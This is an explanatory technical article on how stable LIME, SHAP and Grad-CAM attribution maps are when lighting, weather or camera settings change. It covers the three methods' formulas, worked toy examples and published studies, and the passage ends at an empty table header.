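# Stability of LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM explanations when the scene or the sensor changes

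## The three methods, and what it means for an explanation to be stable

LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM are methods for explaining the output of a neural network. Each takes an input and one of the network's outputs, such as a photograph and the probability the network gives to the label "coyote". It returns an *attribution*, which scores how much each input feature or image region contributed to that output. For images, an attribution usually appears as a heat map laid over the picture. All three methods are *post hoc*, meaning that they work on trained networks that weren't designed to be interpretable. Engineers use them to check whether a network reaches its right answers for acceptable reasons. That check is of little use if the heat map changes whenever the light, weather, place or camera changes, unless the changes in the heat map carry information about the network.

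A motion-triggered wildlife camera might photograph the same coyote at noon and at dusk. The network labels both photographs correctly, but the heat map lies on the animal at noon and mostly on the branches behind it at dusk. *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?* (Li, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar case in Terra Incognita, a collection of about 11,000 camera-trap photographs from four locations. When the network correctly labelled an animal at a location absent from the training data, Grad-CAM also highlighted background such as tree branches. The network may have started to use the branches, in which case the map is a useful warning, or it may still use the animal, in which case the explanation method has gone wrong.

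### How each method assigns credit

**LIME** (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It first cuts the image into *superpixels*, small patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It then makes many copies of the image, each with a random selection of superpixels greyed out, runs the network on every copy, and fits a linear model that predicts the network's output from which superpixels were left visible. The weights $w$ of that linear model are the attribution:

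$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - w\cdot z'\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $z'$ is a string of ones and zeros recording which superpixels are visible, $z$ is the partly grey image that $z'$ describes, and $f(z)$ is the network's output on $z$. The factor $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to copies closer to the original; $D$ is the distance between them, and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls as that distance grows. LIME also caps the number of superpixels with a non-zero weight (ten, in the paper's image example) so that a person can read the result.

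Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a network labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no pattern of visible and hidden superpixels can explain the label, because the tint is everywhere. This limit matters a good deal for changes of light. At dusk, a network might well respond to the overall darkness of a picture, which a map made of patches cannot show.

**SHAP** (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), rests on a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Imagine adding the superpixels to an empty image one at a time, in random order, and noting how far the output rises or falls as each one arrives. The SHAP value of a superpixel is its average effect over all possible orders:

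$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the set of all features, and $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$. Suppose an image has two parts, a coyote and some snow, and the network gives the label "coyote" a probability of 0.1 with neither visible, 0.6 with the animal alone, 0.3 with the snow alone and 0.9 with both. The animal adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 0.55. The snow adds 0.2 or 0.3, so its score is 0.25. The two scores sum to 0.8, the difference between 0.1 and 0.9. Exact SHAP values always have this property, which Lundberg and Lee call *local accuracy*: $f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i$, where $\phi_0$ is the expected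 output when no feature is known.

The formula is impractical to compute exactly because 50 superpixels have about $10^{15}$ subsets, so in practice software samples them. An ordinary network also cannot take an image with missing parts, so they are filled with a *baseline*, such as a grey or black patch, an average image, or pixels from other pictures. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the model's output averaged over the values the hidden features might take given the visible ones. They approximate it by treating features as independent or, more crudely, by setting the hidden features to their average values.

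They also show that LIME's linear regression would return exact SHAP values if the partly hidden images were given the right weights. This is the basis of Kernel SHAP, the version of SHAP that works on any model. LIME gives more weight to images close to the original, whereas Kernel SHAP gives an almost empty image the same weight as an almost complete one. Kernel SHAP therefore depends more on how the network responds to images made up mostly of baseline.

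**Grad-CAM** (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) hides nothing, and reads the inside of the network instead. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks, whose layers slide small filters across the image. Each filter $k$ produces an activation map $A^k$, a grid recording how strongly the filter responded at each position. Grad-CAM takes the last convolutional layer and asks how much the output $y^c$ would rise if the values in each map rose slightly. It averages that gradient over the $Z$ positions of the grid to get one weight per map, adds up the weighted maps, and keeps only the positive part:

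$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr)$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Selvaraju and colleagues use it because negative regions probably belong to other classes in the picture, and the maps located objects less well without it. The resulting map is coarse. For VGG, a standard image classifier, it has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell is 16 pixels wide on an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The smooth blobs in published figures come from stretching this grid over the photograph.

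Grad-CAM works with any differentiable output, not just a class score, so people can apply it to a *control network*, whose output is an action such as a steering angle. But the argument for dropping the negative part does not apply there. If positive angles mean "right", the standard formula removes the regions that steer the car left, even though they are as relevant as those that steer it right.

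### Scene changes and sensor changes

A *scene change* is a change in what the camera photographs, such as fog, nightfall, snow or new terrain. A *sensor change* is a change in how the camera records the same scene, such as a difference in noise, blur, exposure, colour balance or compression. Either can cause a *distribution shift*, a difference between the training data and the data the network now receives.

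Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, divide the causes a little more finely, into composition (the arrangement of objects in the frame), environment (the light) and camera sensor. The three main sensor settings are ISO (sensitivity to light), shutter speed and aperture. To vary light and sensor while keeping composition fixed, they displayed 2,000 pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographed them with the ceiling lamps on or off and with many camera settings, producing 202,000 images. The design controls composition well, but a flat screen is a limited substitute for a real scene because the lamps can't cast new shadows across the pictured objects.

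Outdoors, scene changes and sensor changes tend to occur together. As the light fades, automatic exposure compensates by raising the ISO, which adds noise, or by slowing the shutter, which blurs anything that moves. The dusk photograph of the coyote therefore differs from the noon one by a scene change and probably one or two sensor changes, and someone comparing only those two pictures cannot tell which change altered the map.

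The distinction also affects what we can reasonably expect of the network. Under mild noise, the coyote and all its markings are still in the picture, so the network should generally keep using the same evidence. At nightfall, the colour of the fur may be gone. A network that needed it at noon then has to use something else, and a correct explanation map has to change too.

### What a stable map should do

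*Stability* is how little an attribution changes when the input changes in a way that should not alter the explanation. It is hard to say whether a given change should alter the explanation, but there is a fairly precise answer for two families of change.

If a slight increase in brightness doesn't change the network's prediction, the map should not change either. This property is called *invariance*, and is written $e(h(x)) = e(x)$ for a brightness change $h$ and an attribution $e$. When the image is shifted or rotated, the map should move with the object. This is *equivariance*, written $e(g(x)) = g(e(x))$ for a shift $g$. One can test it by shifting the image, computing the map, shifting the map back and comparing it with the original map. *COSE* (Daroya, Sun and Maji, 2023) bases its tests on this division between photometric and geometric changes.

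Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, derive this requirement from the network's symmetries. If $f(g(x)) = f(x)$ for every $g$ in a group of symmetries, then a faithful explanation of $f$ must respect those symmetries too. If the network lacks a symmetry, the requirement does not apply for that symmetry. They add that we should not expect the equalities to hold exactly, and they score how close each one comes to holding.

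Grad-CAM keeps only positive contributions, which can make it look unstable in steering tests. When a road scene is mirrored left to right, a good control network should reverse its steering angle, so the output changes sign. If positive angles mean right, the regions that pulled the car right now pull it left, and Grad-CAM will tend to drop them. A test that expects a mirrored map would then give the method a lower score because of the sign convention.

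Symmetries in Crabbé and van der Schaar's sense leave the information in the input intact, and another operation can undo each of them. A shift qualifies, and so, roughly, does a modest change of brightness, until pixels saturate at black or white. Fog, heavy blur and nightfall hide information that no operation on the image can restore, so they are not symmetries. The main premise of the argument for an unchanged explanation map therefore fails for the changes that matter most outdoors, and whether the map should have stayed the same depends on what the network did.

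An explanation should therefore also be *responsive*, meaning that the map should change when the network's output changes, and more generally when its evidence does. Daroya and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of a flamingo. After one alteration, the network still labels it a flamingo and the Grad-CAM map keeps its shape. After another, the network labels it an ibis and the map shifts to different parts of the image. They found that stability and responsiveness often conflict, as one would expect, since the easiest way for a map to be stable is to respond to very little.

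### Three sources of a changed map

When two maps differ, the difference can come from three places.

An explanation can be unstable because the method itself is random. Each call to LIME draws a new set of greyed-out copies of the image and fits a new linear model, so two runs on the same image can disagree. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) calls LIME unstable by design for this reason and notes that a feature's weight can even change sign between runs. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) also lists sampling as a source of uncertainty in LIME explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues had described their method as fairly robust to sampling noise because the distance weighting damps it. The disagreement is partly about how many copies are used, since sampling error shrinks as that number grows. Sampled versions of SHAP have the same problem.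 Grad-CAM uses one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass, with no random numbers, so the same image gives the same map.

It can come from *the method's sensitivity to the input*, with the network doing what it did before. Crabbé and van der Schaar show a picture of a T-shirt and a transformed copy to which an invariant network assigns exactly the same probability. Gradient SHAP, a variant that estimates SHAP values from gradients, gives the two pictures visibly different maps. (Gradient SHAP also samples at random, so some of that difference may belong to the previous source. Only a second run on the unchanged picture would tell.)

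An explanation can also change because of *a real change in what the network uses*. In the best-known example, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a flawed classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal. A LIME map that highlights the snow is correct about this classifier, and a method designed to keep its map on the animal would have hidden the flaw. When 27 graduate students saw ten of the classifier's predictions, 10 trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they also saw the explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

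Running the method twice on one image isolates the randomness. Separating the other two sources is much harder, because an unchanged label is only weak evidence that the network is still reaching its answer in the same way. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, trained a small two-layer network on a toy problem and changed its inputs slightly. Every changed point kept its label, but the network's internal representations of some points were far from that of the original and close to those of examples from the other class. The network had reached the same answer in a different way for those points, so a change in the explanation map would have been correct.

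Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three networks to classify chest X-rays and compared each network's explanation maps before and after fine-tuning, a late stage of training that adjusts more of the network. They used 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times, and scored how much the highlighted regions overlapped from 0 to 1.

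| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ are close relatives of Grad-CAM, yet InceptionV3 looks the most stable with one and DenseNet201 with the other. Each row compares the same two versions of a network on the same images, so the gap between its columns can only come from the method. Elangovan and Ting conclude that stability depends on the network and method together, and that anyone who bases a claim on a single method should say so. The abstract's phrase "reversed stability rankings" is a bit strong, because ResNet50V2 comes last with both methods. Their experiment also changes the network and keeps the images the same, so it bears on dusk and fog only by analogy, but the same reasoning applies.

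### Whether explanations ought to be stable

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, made the standard case that similar inputs should get similar explanations. They argue that an explanation presented as valid around a point should stay roughly constant near that point, and that a simple explanation must hold nearby if someone wants to use it to predict what the complicated network will do there. They measured the largest change in attribution per unit of change in the input within a small neighbourhood, and found that LIME and SHAP in particular often scored badly on this measure even where the prediction barely changed.

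Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask whether an explanation should include background noise when an image classifier relies partly on the object and partly on that noise, and the noise matters only for some inputs. They doubt there is a single answer. For debugging, where the aim is to trace the output exactly back to the input, they think the explanation should probably include the noise. For understanding the phenomenon behind the data, they want the explanation to include only what the network uses consistently, which may require the explanation to be more stable than the network.

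Agarwal and colleagues reply that the goal of an explanation is to represent the network's behaviour, so it should vary wherever that behaviour varies. The older measure, on their account, quietly assumes that a network treats similar inputs alike. For SHAP one can put a number on this. Because the scores sum to the output minus a constant, any two inputs $x$ and $x'$ explained against the same baseline satisfy

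$$\sum_i \bigl|\phi_i(x) - \phi_i(x')\bigr| \;\ge\; \bigl|f(x) - f(x')\bigr|$$

If a little fog drops the network's confidence from 0.9 to 0.4, exact SHAP values must change by at least 0.5 in total, so an unchanged SHAP map would be wrong. LIME and Grad-CAM explanations are not constrained this way and can fail to reflect the drop.

Stability is also a poor target by itself because it is so easy to achieve. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, observe that a constant explanation, the same map for every image, has the lowest possible sensitivity. The same objection applies to *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026), which treats stability as an axiom of reliability, covering small perturbations, redundant features, model updates and mild distribution shift. It scores stability as $1/(1+\Delta)$,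 where $\Delta$ is the average change in the explanation, so a constant map has $\Delta = 0$ and gets a perfect score. Sengupta and colleagues do say that their index complements measures of *faithfulness* (how well an attribution reflects what the model actually used) and cannot replace them. Yeh and colleagues also found that moderate smoothing, which averages explanations over nearby inputs, usually made explanations both more stable and more faithful. That would make sense if much of the instability came from the explanation method itself.

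Hancox-Li (2020) argues in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations* that robustness matters to the extent that we want explanations to pick out real patterns in the world. One reason given is that instruments have finite precision, so an explanation that changes when its input varies within the margin of error is partly an explanation of the error. For cameras, this is a strong argument for stability when the sensor changes, but a much weaker one when the scene changes. Noise and compression are recording errors, whereas nightfall is a real change in the world that an explanation may legitimately depend on.

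Hancox-Li mainly defines an explanation as robust if several partly independent methods or models arrive at it, which is different from stability. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) proposes a similar criterion, that methods with the same goal should agree about the same model and input, and should give distinct explanations for distinct ones. The second requirement is there because methods can agree for the wrong reasons, as two edge detectors would. When good explanations differ, Hancox-Li sees a moral hazard, since an organisation can publish whichever one looks best. Elangovan and Ting make the same complaint about reporting only the attribution method that makes a network seem stable.

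Hancox-Li also disputes the idea that an unstable explanation is good enough for debugging. Whether it is depends on what debugging includes. A lane-keeping network might steer by the painted line at noon and by the kerb at dusk. To discover this, an engineer needs a map that changes when the network's evidence changes, so a steadier map would be worse. But choosing a fix, such as collecting more dusk footage or retraining the network on roads without kerbs, requires knowing which cues still mark the lane when the light changes, and a faithful map of one network on one evening cannot show that.

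## Why an attribution changes when the image changes

An attribution map can change because the evidence the network uses has changed, or because of how the explanation method takes gradients, fills in missing patches or divides up the image. For a real photograph, nobody knows for certain what the network used. Most examples in this section are therefore functions of two or four numbers, for which we can work out by hand both what the network does and what each method returns.

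### Gradients jump at corners

Many convolutional networks apply the ReLU function after each layer, which makes them piecewise linear. The space of possible images divides into regions where the output is a linear function of the pixels, so the gradient is constant within each region but jumps at the border. The smallest example is a network with a single ReLU, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, which equals $\max(x_1,x_2)$.

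At the input $(1.00, 0.99)$ the output is 1.00 and the gradient is $(1, 0)$, because a small rise in $x_1$ raises the output and a small rise in $x_2$ does not change it. At $(0.99, 1.00)$ the output is still 1.00, but the gradient is $(0, 1)$. Changing each pixel by about one per cent therefore moves all the attribution from $x_1$ to $x_2$.

The SHAP scores barely change between the two inputs. With a baseline of 0, $x_1$ adds 1.00 if it comes first and 0.01 if it comes second, so its score is 0.505. The other pixel adds 0.99 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its score is 0.495. The two scores swap at the second input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola divide the change in attribution by the change in input, which gives 100 for the gradient and 1 for SHAP. If the two inputs were ten times closer together, the ratio would be 1,000 for the gradient and still 1 for SHAP.

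Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 pictures that a small classifier called SqueezeNet labelled correctly from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They searched for tiny alterations that kept the classifier's label but changed the attribution map as much as possible. With changes of at most 8 brightness levels per pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255, they moved the highlighted region in a picture of a lorry to the cloud above it.

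That search finds the worst case, whereas changes in the weather aren't chosen to alter the map. The control condition, which used random noise, is more relevant to cameras. After 8 levels were randomly added or subtracted at each pixel, the new maps shared on average less than 30% of their 1,000 highest-scored pixels with the originals. (Two unrelated maps of that size would share about 2%.) This held for plain gradients and for two related methods, DeepLIFT and *integrated gradients*. The latter averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the image and multiplies that average by the difference between the two. But the noise mostly scrambled local detail and left the overall shape of the maps much the same, so I would expect less damage in a method that scores whole patches or grid cells.

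Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the difference between the two maps to the network's fragility, not to a fault in gradient maps. On their account, each map correctly measures how sensitive the network is to tiny changes at its own image. The example of the maximum supports this, since at $(1.00, 0.99)$ a tiny rise in $x_2$ leaves the maximum unchanged. But someone reading a heat map usually wants to know which pixels the output is based on. In the example, a sensible answer at both inputs is "both, about equally", which is close to what SHAP gives.

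### How smoothness limits the change

SHAP is steadier here because it adds up differences between outputs and never takes a derivative. Suppose that the network is *Lipschitz* with constant $L$, meaning that its output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in its input:

$$|f(x)-f(x')| \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

Now hide the same features in two images $x$ and $x'$, and fill the gaps from the same fixed baseline. The two masked images are at least as close together as the originals were, so their outputs differ by at most $L\lVert x-x'\rVert$. A SHAP value is a weighted average of differences $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$, with weights that sum to 1. Each of the two terms can move by at most $L\lVert x-x'\rVert$, and therefore

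$$|\phi_i(x)-\phi_i(x')| \le 2L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

For the maximum, $L=1$ and the two inputs are 0.014 apart, so each score can change by at most 0.028 under the bound, and each changes by 0.010. The same argument works for superpixels if both images are divided into the same ones.

Two papers prove versions of this result under different assumptions. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) sets hidden features to zero and assumes only that the network is smooth for most pairs of nearby inputs. Its guarantee also holds for most pairs, but possibly for fewer of them, because the network must also be smooth on masked images, which look little like the data. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) assumes a single $L$ for all possible inputs. It shows that the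 whole list of $d$ SHAP values moves by at most $2\sqrt{d}\,L$ times the change in the input, and that this bound also holds when the software averages over fillings drawn from other images.

Both proofs concern exact SHAP values. Sengupta and colleagues note that an unstable method for sampling subsets or estimating the hidden features can break the continuity that such proofs depend on.

More realistic fillings can weaken the guarantee. If the software fills a gap with values that are plausible given the visible pixels, Lin and colleagues replace $L$ with $L+2BM$, where $B$ is the largest possible output and $M$ measures how fast the plausible fillings change as the visible pixels change. Their formula for normally distributed features gives $M=0$ when the features are independent and about 5 for two standardised features with a correlation of 0.99. In the second case, the constant for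 a model that outputs a probability ($B=1$) rises from $L$ to about $L+10$. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph have nearly the same values, so $M$ is probably large for images.

Even the simpler bound is of little use for a change of light. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and raising all of them by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 moves the image a distance of $0.1\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 39$. When the output is a probability, a SHAP value lies between −1 and 1 and can't change by more than 2 anyway, so the bound is informative only if $L$ is below about 0.026. Ordinary networks have a larger $L$ than that. If an adversarial alteration of 8 levels per pixel takes the probability of a label from 0.9 to 0.1, $L$ must be at least 0.066. Lin and colleagues describe their bounds as often overly conservative, because the bounds depend on the network's worst behaviour over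 all inputs.

An intermediate step in Khan and colleagues' proof is more useful in practice, because it needs no Lipschitz constant at all:

$$|\phi_i(x)-\phi_i(x')| \le 2\max_S\,|v_x(S)-v_{x'}(S)|$$

If the exact SHAP value of the coyote's head falls by 0.4 between noon and dusk, the network's outputs for the two photographs must differ by at least 0.2 under at least one mask. So the network responded differently to the two scenes, but it may have done so only on mostly grey masked images, which no camera would take. An engineer who keeps the outputs for the masked images can check this.

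Keeping the gradient stable requires a stronger condition. A small change $\delta$ in the image changes the gradient by roughly $H\delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the output. A limit on $L$ does not limit $H$, and at a ReLU corner the second derivative is infinite. Ghorbani and colleagues show that, for a single neuron, the worst-case relative change in the gradient grows with the number of input pixels. This fits their finding that the maps for 32-by-32 images were harder to disturb than those for the larger ImageNet photographs.

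*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) explains geometrically how the map can change so much when the output doesn't. All the images that produce exactly the same output form a surface, and the gradient is always at right angles to it. If the surface bends sharply, a small move along it changes the gradient's direction a lot. For $\max(x_1,x_2)=1$, the surface is a pair of lines that meet at a right angle at $(1,1)$, and our two inputs are on either side of that corner.

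Their theorem covers networks that use softplus, a rounded version of ReLU with a parameter $\beta$ that sets how sharp the corner is. If $n(x)$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, and $p$ and $q$ are two nearby images with the same output, then

$$\lVert n(p)-n(q)\rVert \le |\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p,q) \le \beta\,C\,d(p,q).$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of the surface in that neighbourhood, $C$ depends on the network's weights, and $d$ is the distance along the surface (0.020 in our example, compared with 0.014 in a straight line). The theorem also requires that the gradient not shrink to zero nearby and that the surface there be connected.

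If we smooth the maximum using softplus with $\beta=10$, the gradient moves only from $(0.525, 0.475)$ to $(0.475, 0.525)$, and the ratio drops from 100 to 5. With $\beta=1$ the ratio drops to 0.5, but the smoothed function outputs 1.69 at both points, where the original outputs 1.00, so this very steady gradient is that of a noticeably different function.

Dombrowski and colleagues also carried out a deliberate attack, altering photographs so that each one's map copied the map of an unrelated picture. For example, they gave a dog the map of a cat. The network's outputs typically changed by only about a thousandth. They did this for six explanation methods that use gradients or pass relevance backwards through the network. LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM were not among them.

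Whether Grad-CAM has the same weakness depends on what comes after the last convolutional layer. In ResNet, a common family of classifiers, the network averages each activation map and feeds the averages into one linear layer. The gradient of a class score, before the network turns it into a probability, with respect to an activation is therefore the same for every image and can't jump. VGG has several ReLU layers at that point, so its Grad-CAM weights can jump, as the gradient of the maximum does. The weights can also jump in control networks with ReLU layers between the last convolution and the steering angle.

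Vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, usually have smooth activation functions, so their output has no corners, but its curvature can still be high. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) find that low curvature doesn't protect every kind of map on these networks. People often explain a transformer by displaying its attention weights, which determine how much each patch draws on the others. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that how much an attacker can change such a map depends on how concentrated the attention can become. Training that makes the gradient steadier may therefore leave the attention map as unstable as before, or make it less stable.

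### Baselines and exposure

The bound for SHAP assumed a fixed baseline, but a fixed baseline can cause the attribution to change when the exposure changes.

For a linear network, the SHAP value of a pixel is its weight times its difference from the baseline, $\phi_i=w_i(x_i-b_i)$. Suppose the weights are $(2,-1)$, the input is $(1,1)$ and the baseline is 0. The output is 1 and the SHAP values are $(2,-1)$. If we brighten both pixels by 0.5 and lower the network's bias (the constant it adds to its output) by 0.5, the lower bias cancels the effect of the brightening and the output is still 1, but the SHAP values become $(3,-1.5)$. If we also move the baseline to 0.5, they return to $(2,-1)$.

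In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) took a network that classifies handwritten digits and shifted its input pixels from the range [0, 1] to [−1, 0]. They adjusted the biases in the first layer so that every later value in the network stayed the same. Plain gradients did not change. Integrated gradients changed when the baseline was zero, but not when it was a black image, because the pixel value for black shifts with the scale.

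The black baseline worked only because the shift was the same at every pixel. When Kindermans and colleagues added a faint chequered pattern to every image, and again adjusted the biases to cancel it, the pattern appeared in the integrated-gradients maps with either baseline. A camera with a dirty lens or uneven illumination adds a similar fixed pattern.

Their test compares two networks, but the effect can occur in just one. This matters because a real network doesn't adjust its biases when a cloud passes. With weights $(2,-2)$ and a bias of 0, a network's output depends only on the difference between the two pixels, so brightening both equally doesn't change it. For the input $(1, 0.5)$, the output is 1 and the SHAP values from a baseline of 0 are $(2,-1)$. Adding 0.5 to both pixels leaves the output at 1 but changes the SHAP values to $(3,-2)$. The same thing happens when software subtracts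 each picture's average brightness before the network sees it, if someone computes the explanation on the raw pixels.

A harder objection to answer is that the zero baseline makes a different comparison on each of the two scales used by Kindermans and colleagues. Zero means black on the first scale and white on the second, so the image is compared with a black page in one case and a white page in the other, and it isn't obviously a fault that the two maps differ. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution makes assumptions of this kind and that authors should report the reference they used. I think that is right, so anyone who compares attributions across exposures has to state whether the baseline changed with the exposure, because this can decide the result.

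LIME has its own version of this choice. The original paper greys out hidden superpixels, whereas the standard software by default fills each one with its own average colour. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, work out what LIME returns for a linear network once it has drawn enough samples. The score of superpixel $J_j$ is

$$\beta_j=\sum_{u\in J_j}\lambda_u\,(\xi_u-\bar\xi_u),$$

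where $\lambda_u$ is the network's weight for pixel $u$, $\xi_u$ is the pixel's value and $\bar\xi_u$ is the value that replaces it. If the replacement is the superpixel's average, uniform brightening raises $\xi_u$ and $\bar\xi_u$ equally and cancels out. If the replacement is a fixed grey or black, it doesn't.

When LIME fills a superpixel of plain snow with its average colour, the superpixel looks the same, so it gets a score near zero even if the network relies on snow. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) took a photograph of a sticking plaster and tried eight rules for choosing the replacement colour. None made the plaster the most important region, although the network's gradient suggested that it mattered. Fog worsens the problem by making every patch more uniform. In a linear network, fog that leaves a quarter of the contrast cuts every LIME score to a quarter.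 Real fog obscures distant objects more, so it would reduce their scores more and could change which superpixel ranks first.

There may be no single right baseline for nightfall. If the software fills the gaps in a night photograph with patches from daytime pictures, the SHAP values divide up the difference between the network's output for that photograph and its output for a typical daytime scene, and darkness can get much of the credit. If the patches come from other night pictures, the values divide up the difference from the output for a typical night scene. An engineer who wants to know why the car braked here and not on the rest of the drive probably wants night patches, but daytime patches are needed to find out how nightfall affected the network.

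### LIME cuts up each picture afresh

LIME normally computes a new set of superpixels for every image. Its default algorithm, *quickshift*, groups pixels that are close in both position and colour. A change in lighting or an increase in noise can therefore move the superpixel boundaries, even if the network's output stays the same.

Garreau and Mardaoui show how much this can matter by analysing a network that outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is lit and 0 otherwise. When LIME replaces hidden superpixels with black, a superpixel that contains the whole shape gets a score of 1. If the boundaries instead split the shape among $p$ superpixels and LIME weights all its masked copies about equally, each of those superpixels gets roughly $1/2^{p-1}$, which is 0.5 for two and 0.25 for three.

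Suppose the shape is the coyote's head, and the network also adds 0.4 to its output if it finds a patch of snow. LIME scores for a sum of two functions are the sum of the separate scores, so the snow always gets 0.4. At noon the head is one superpixel with a score of 1, so it ranks highest. At dusk, noise breaks the head into three superpixels that score 0.25 each, so the snow ranks highest even though the network has done the same thing both times. SHAP is less affected because it would give each third of the head 0.33, but each would still rank below the snow.

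Working with medical images, Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek (2021) report in *LIMEcraft* that noise can greatly disrupt how superpixels form, and so can change the areas that LIME marks as relevant. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested seven methods on a network that reads digits and found LIME the least stable, which they blame on its small number of coarse superpixels. Unless they fixed the random seeds, however, their measurements also include differences that LIME would produce between two runs on the same image.

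Those differences can be large. *Repeat-run agreement* is the similarity between two attributions for the same input computed with different random seeds. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) measured it in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* for a ResNet that sorts scanned documents, using the correlation between the rankings of all the regions (1 means identical rankings). It was 0.43 with quickshift, 0.79 with SLIC (another common superpixel algorithm) and 0.98 with a plain grid of 4 by 4 cells. The number of regions probably explains much of this, because the linear model estimates one score per region from a limited number of masked copies. When they combined boxes around the text with a background grid, agreement fell steadily from 0.84 to 0.62 as the grid became finer. *Beyond Pixels* (2024) describes a similar case in a photograph of a gorilla, where one algorithm gave steadier scores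 than most of the others only because its segments were too broad.

Lindl and colleagues found much better agreement on photographs. They kept the superpixels fixed, ran LIME ten times on each of 100 ImageNet pictures, and obtained a Kendall's W of 0.889 for the ten highest-ranked superpixels, where 1 means all the runs agree. The two results are compatible because most superpixels in a photograph have scores near zero. Their order is largely noise, which lowers a correlation over all regions but hardly affects the top ten. Superpixel algorithms are also poorly suited to scanned pages, because they group pixels by colour and most of the page is white.

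*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* lists two sources of variation in LIME besides random sampling. One is the settings, such as the number of samples and their distance from the input. The other is the input itself, since an explanation can make the model look credible for one input but not another.

The test for the settings used artificial data with eight features. A decision tree split the data into six groups using the first three features, and within each group a different set of three features determined the label. In several groups, LIME picked the features that separated the groups and missed the ones that determined the label within them. For one such group, LIME found the right features when the samples were drawn ten times closer to the input. In LIME for images, the corresponding setting is the width $\sigma$ of the distance weighting. A larger $\sigma$ gives more influence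 to copies with much of the picture missing, so two laboratories using different widths could get different maps from the same network and photograph, even with unlimited samples.

In the same study, the credibility of LIME's explanations differed between inputs for a text classifier that was right about 92% of the time. LIME chose the same relevant words on every run for one document, but the words it chose for another gave no indication of the topic. None of these experiments used images, but they suggest that camera tests should measure repeat-run agreement on both the clear photograph and the foggy one, because good agreement on the first does not guarantee it on the second.

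More samples will fix only part of this. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that LIME's scores settle on fixed values as the number of masked copies grows, but only for a particular set of superpixels. Their bound on how many copies are enough grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels, which is far too pessimistic to use as a guide. If dusk has changed the superpixels, even unlimited sampling will give precise scores for a different set of superpixels from the one at noon.

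### When the evidence has moved

In the remaining case, the change in the map is correct. For example, a network's last convolutional layer might have two channels, each a 2 by 2 grid. In the order top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right, channel 1 is $(4,1,0,0)$ and channel 2 is $(0,0,1,3)$. The class score is 2 times the average of channel 1 plus 0.8 times the average of channel 2. Each average is over four cells, so the Grad-CAM weights are $2/4 = 0.5$ and $0.8/4 = 0.2$. Fog then cuts every value in channel 1 to a quarter and leaves channel 2 unchanged.

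| Cell | Map, clear | Map, fog | Clear, peak set to 1 | Fog, peak set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
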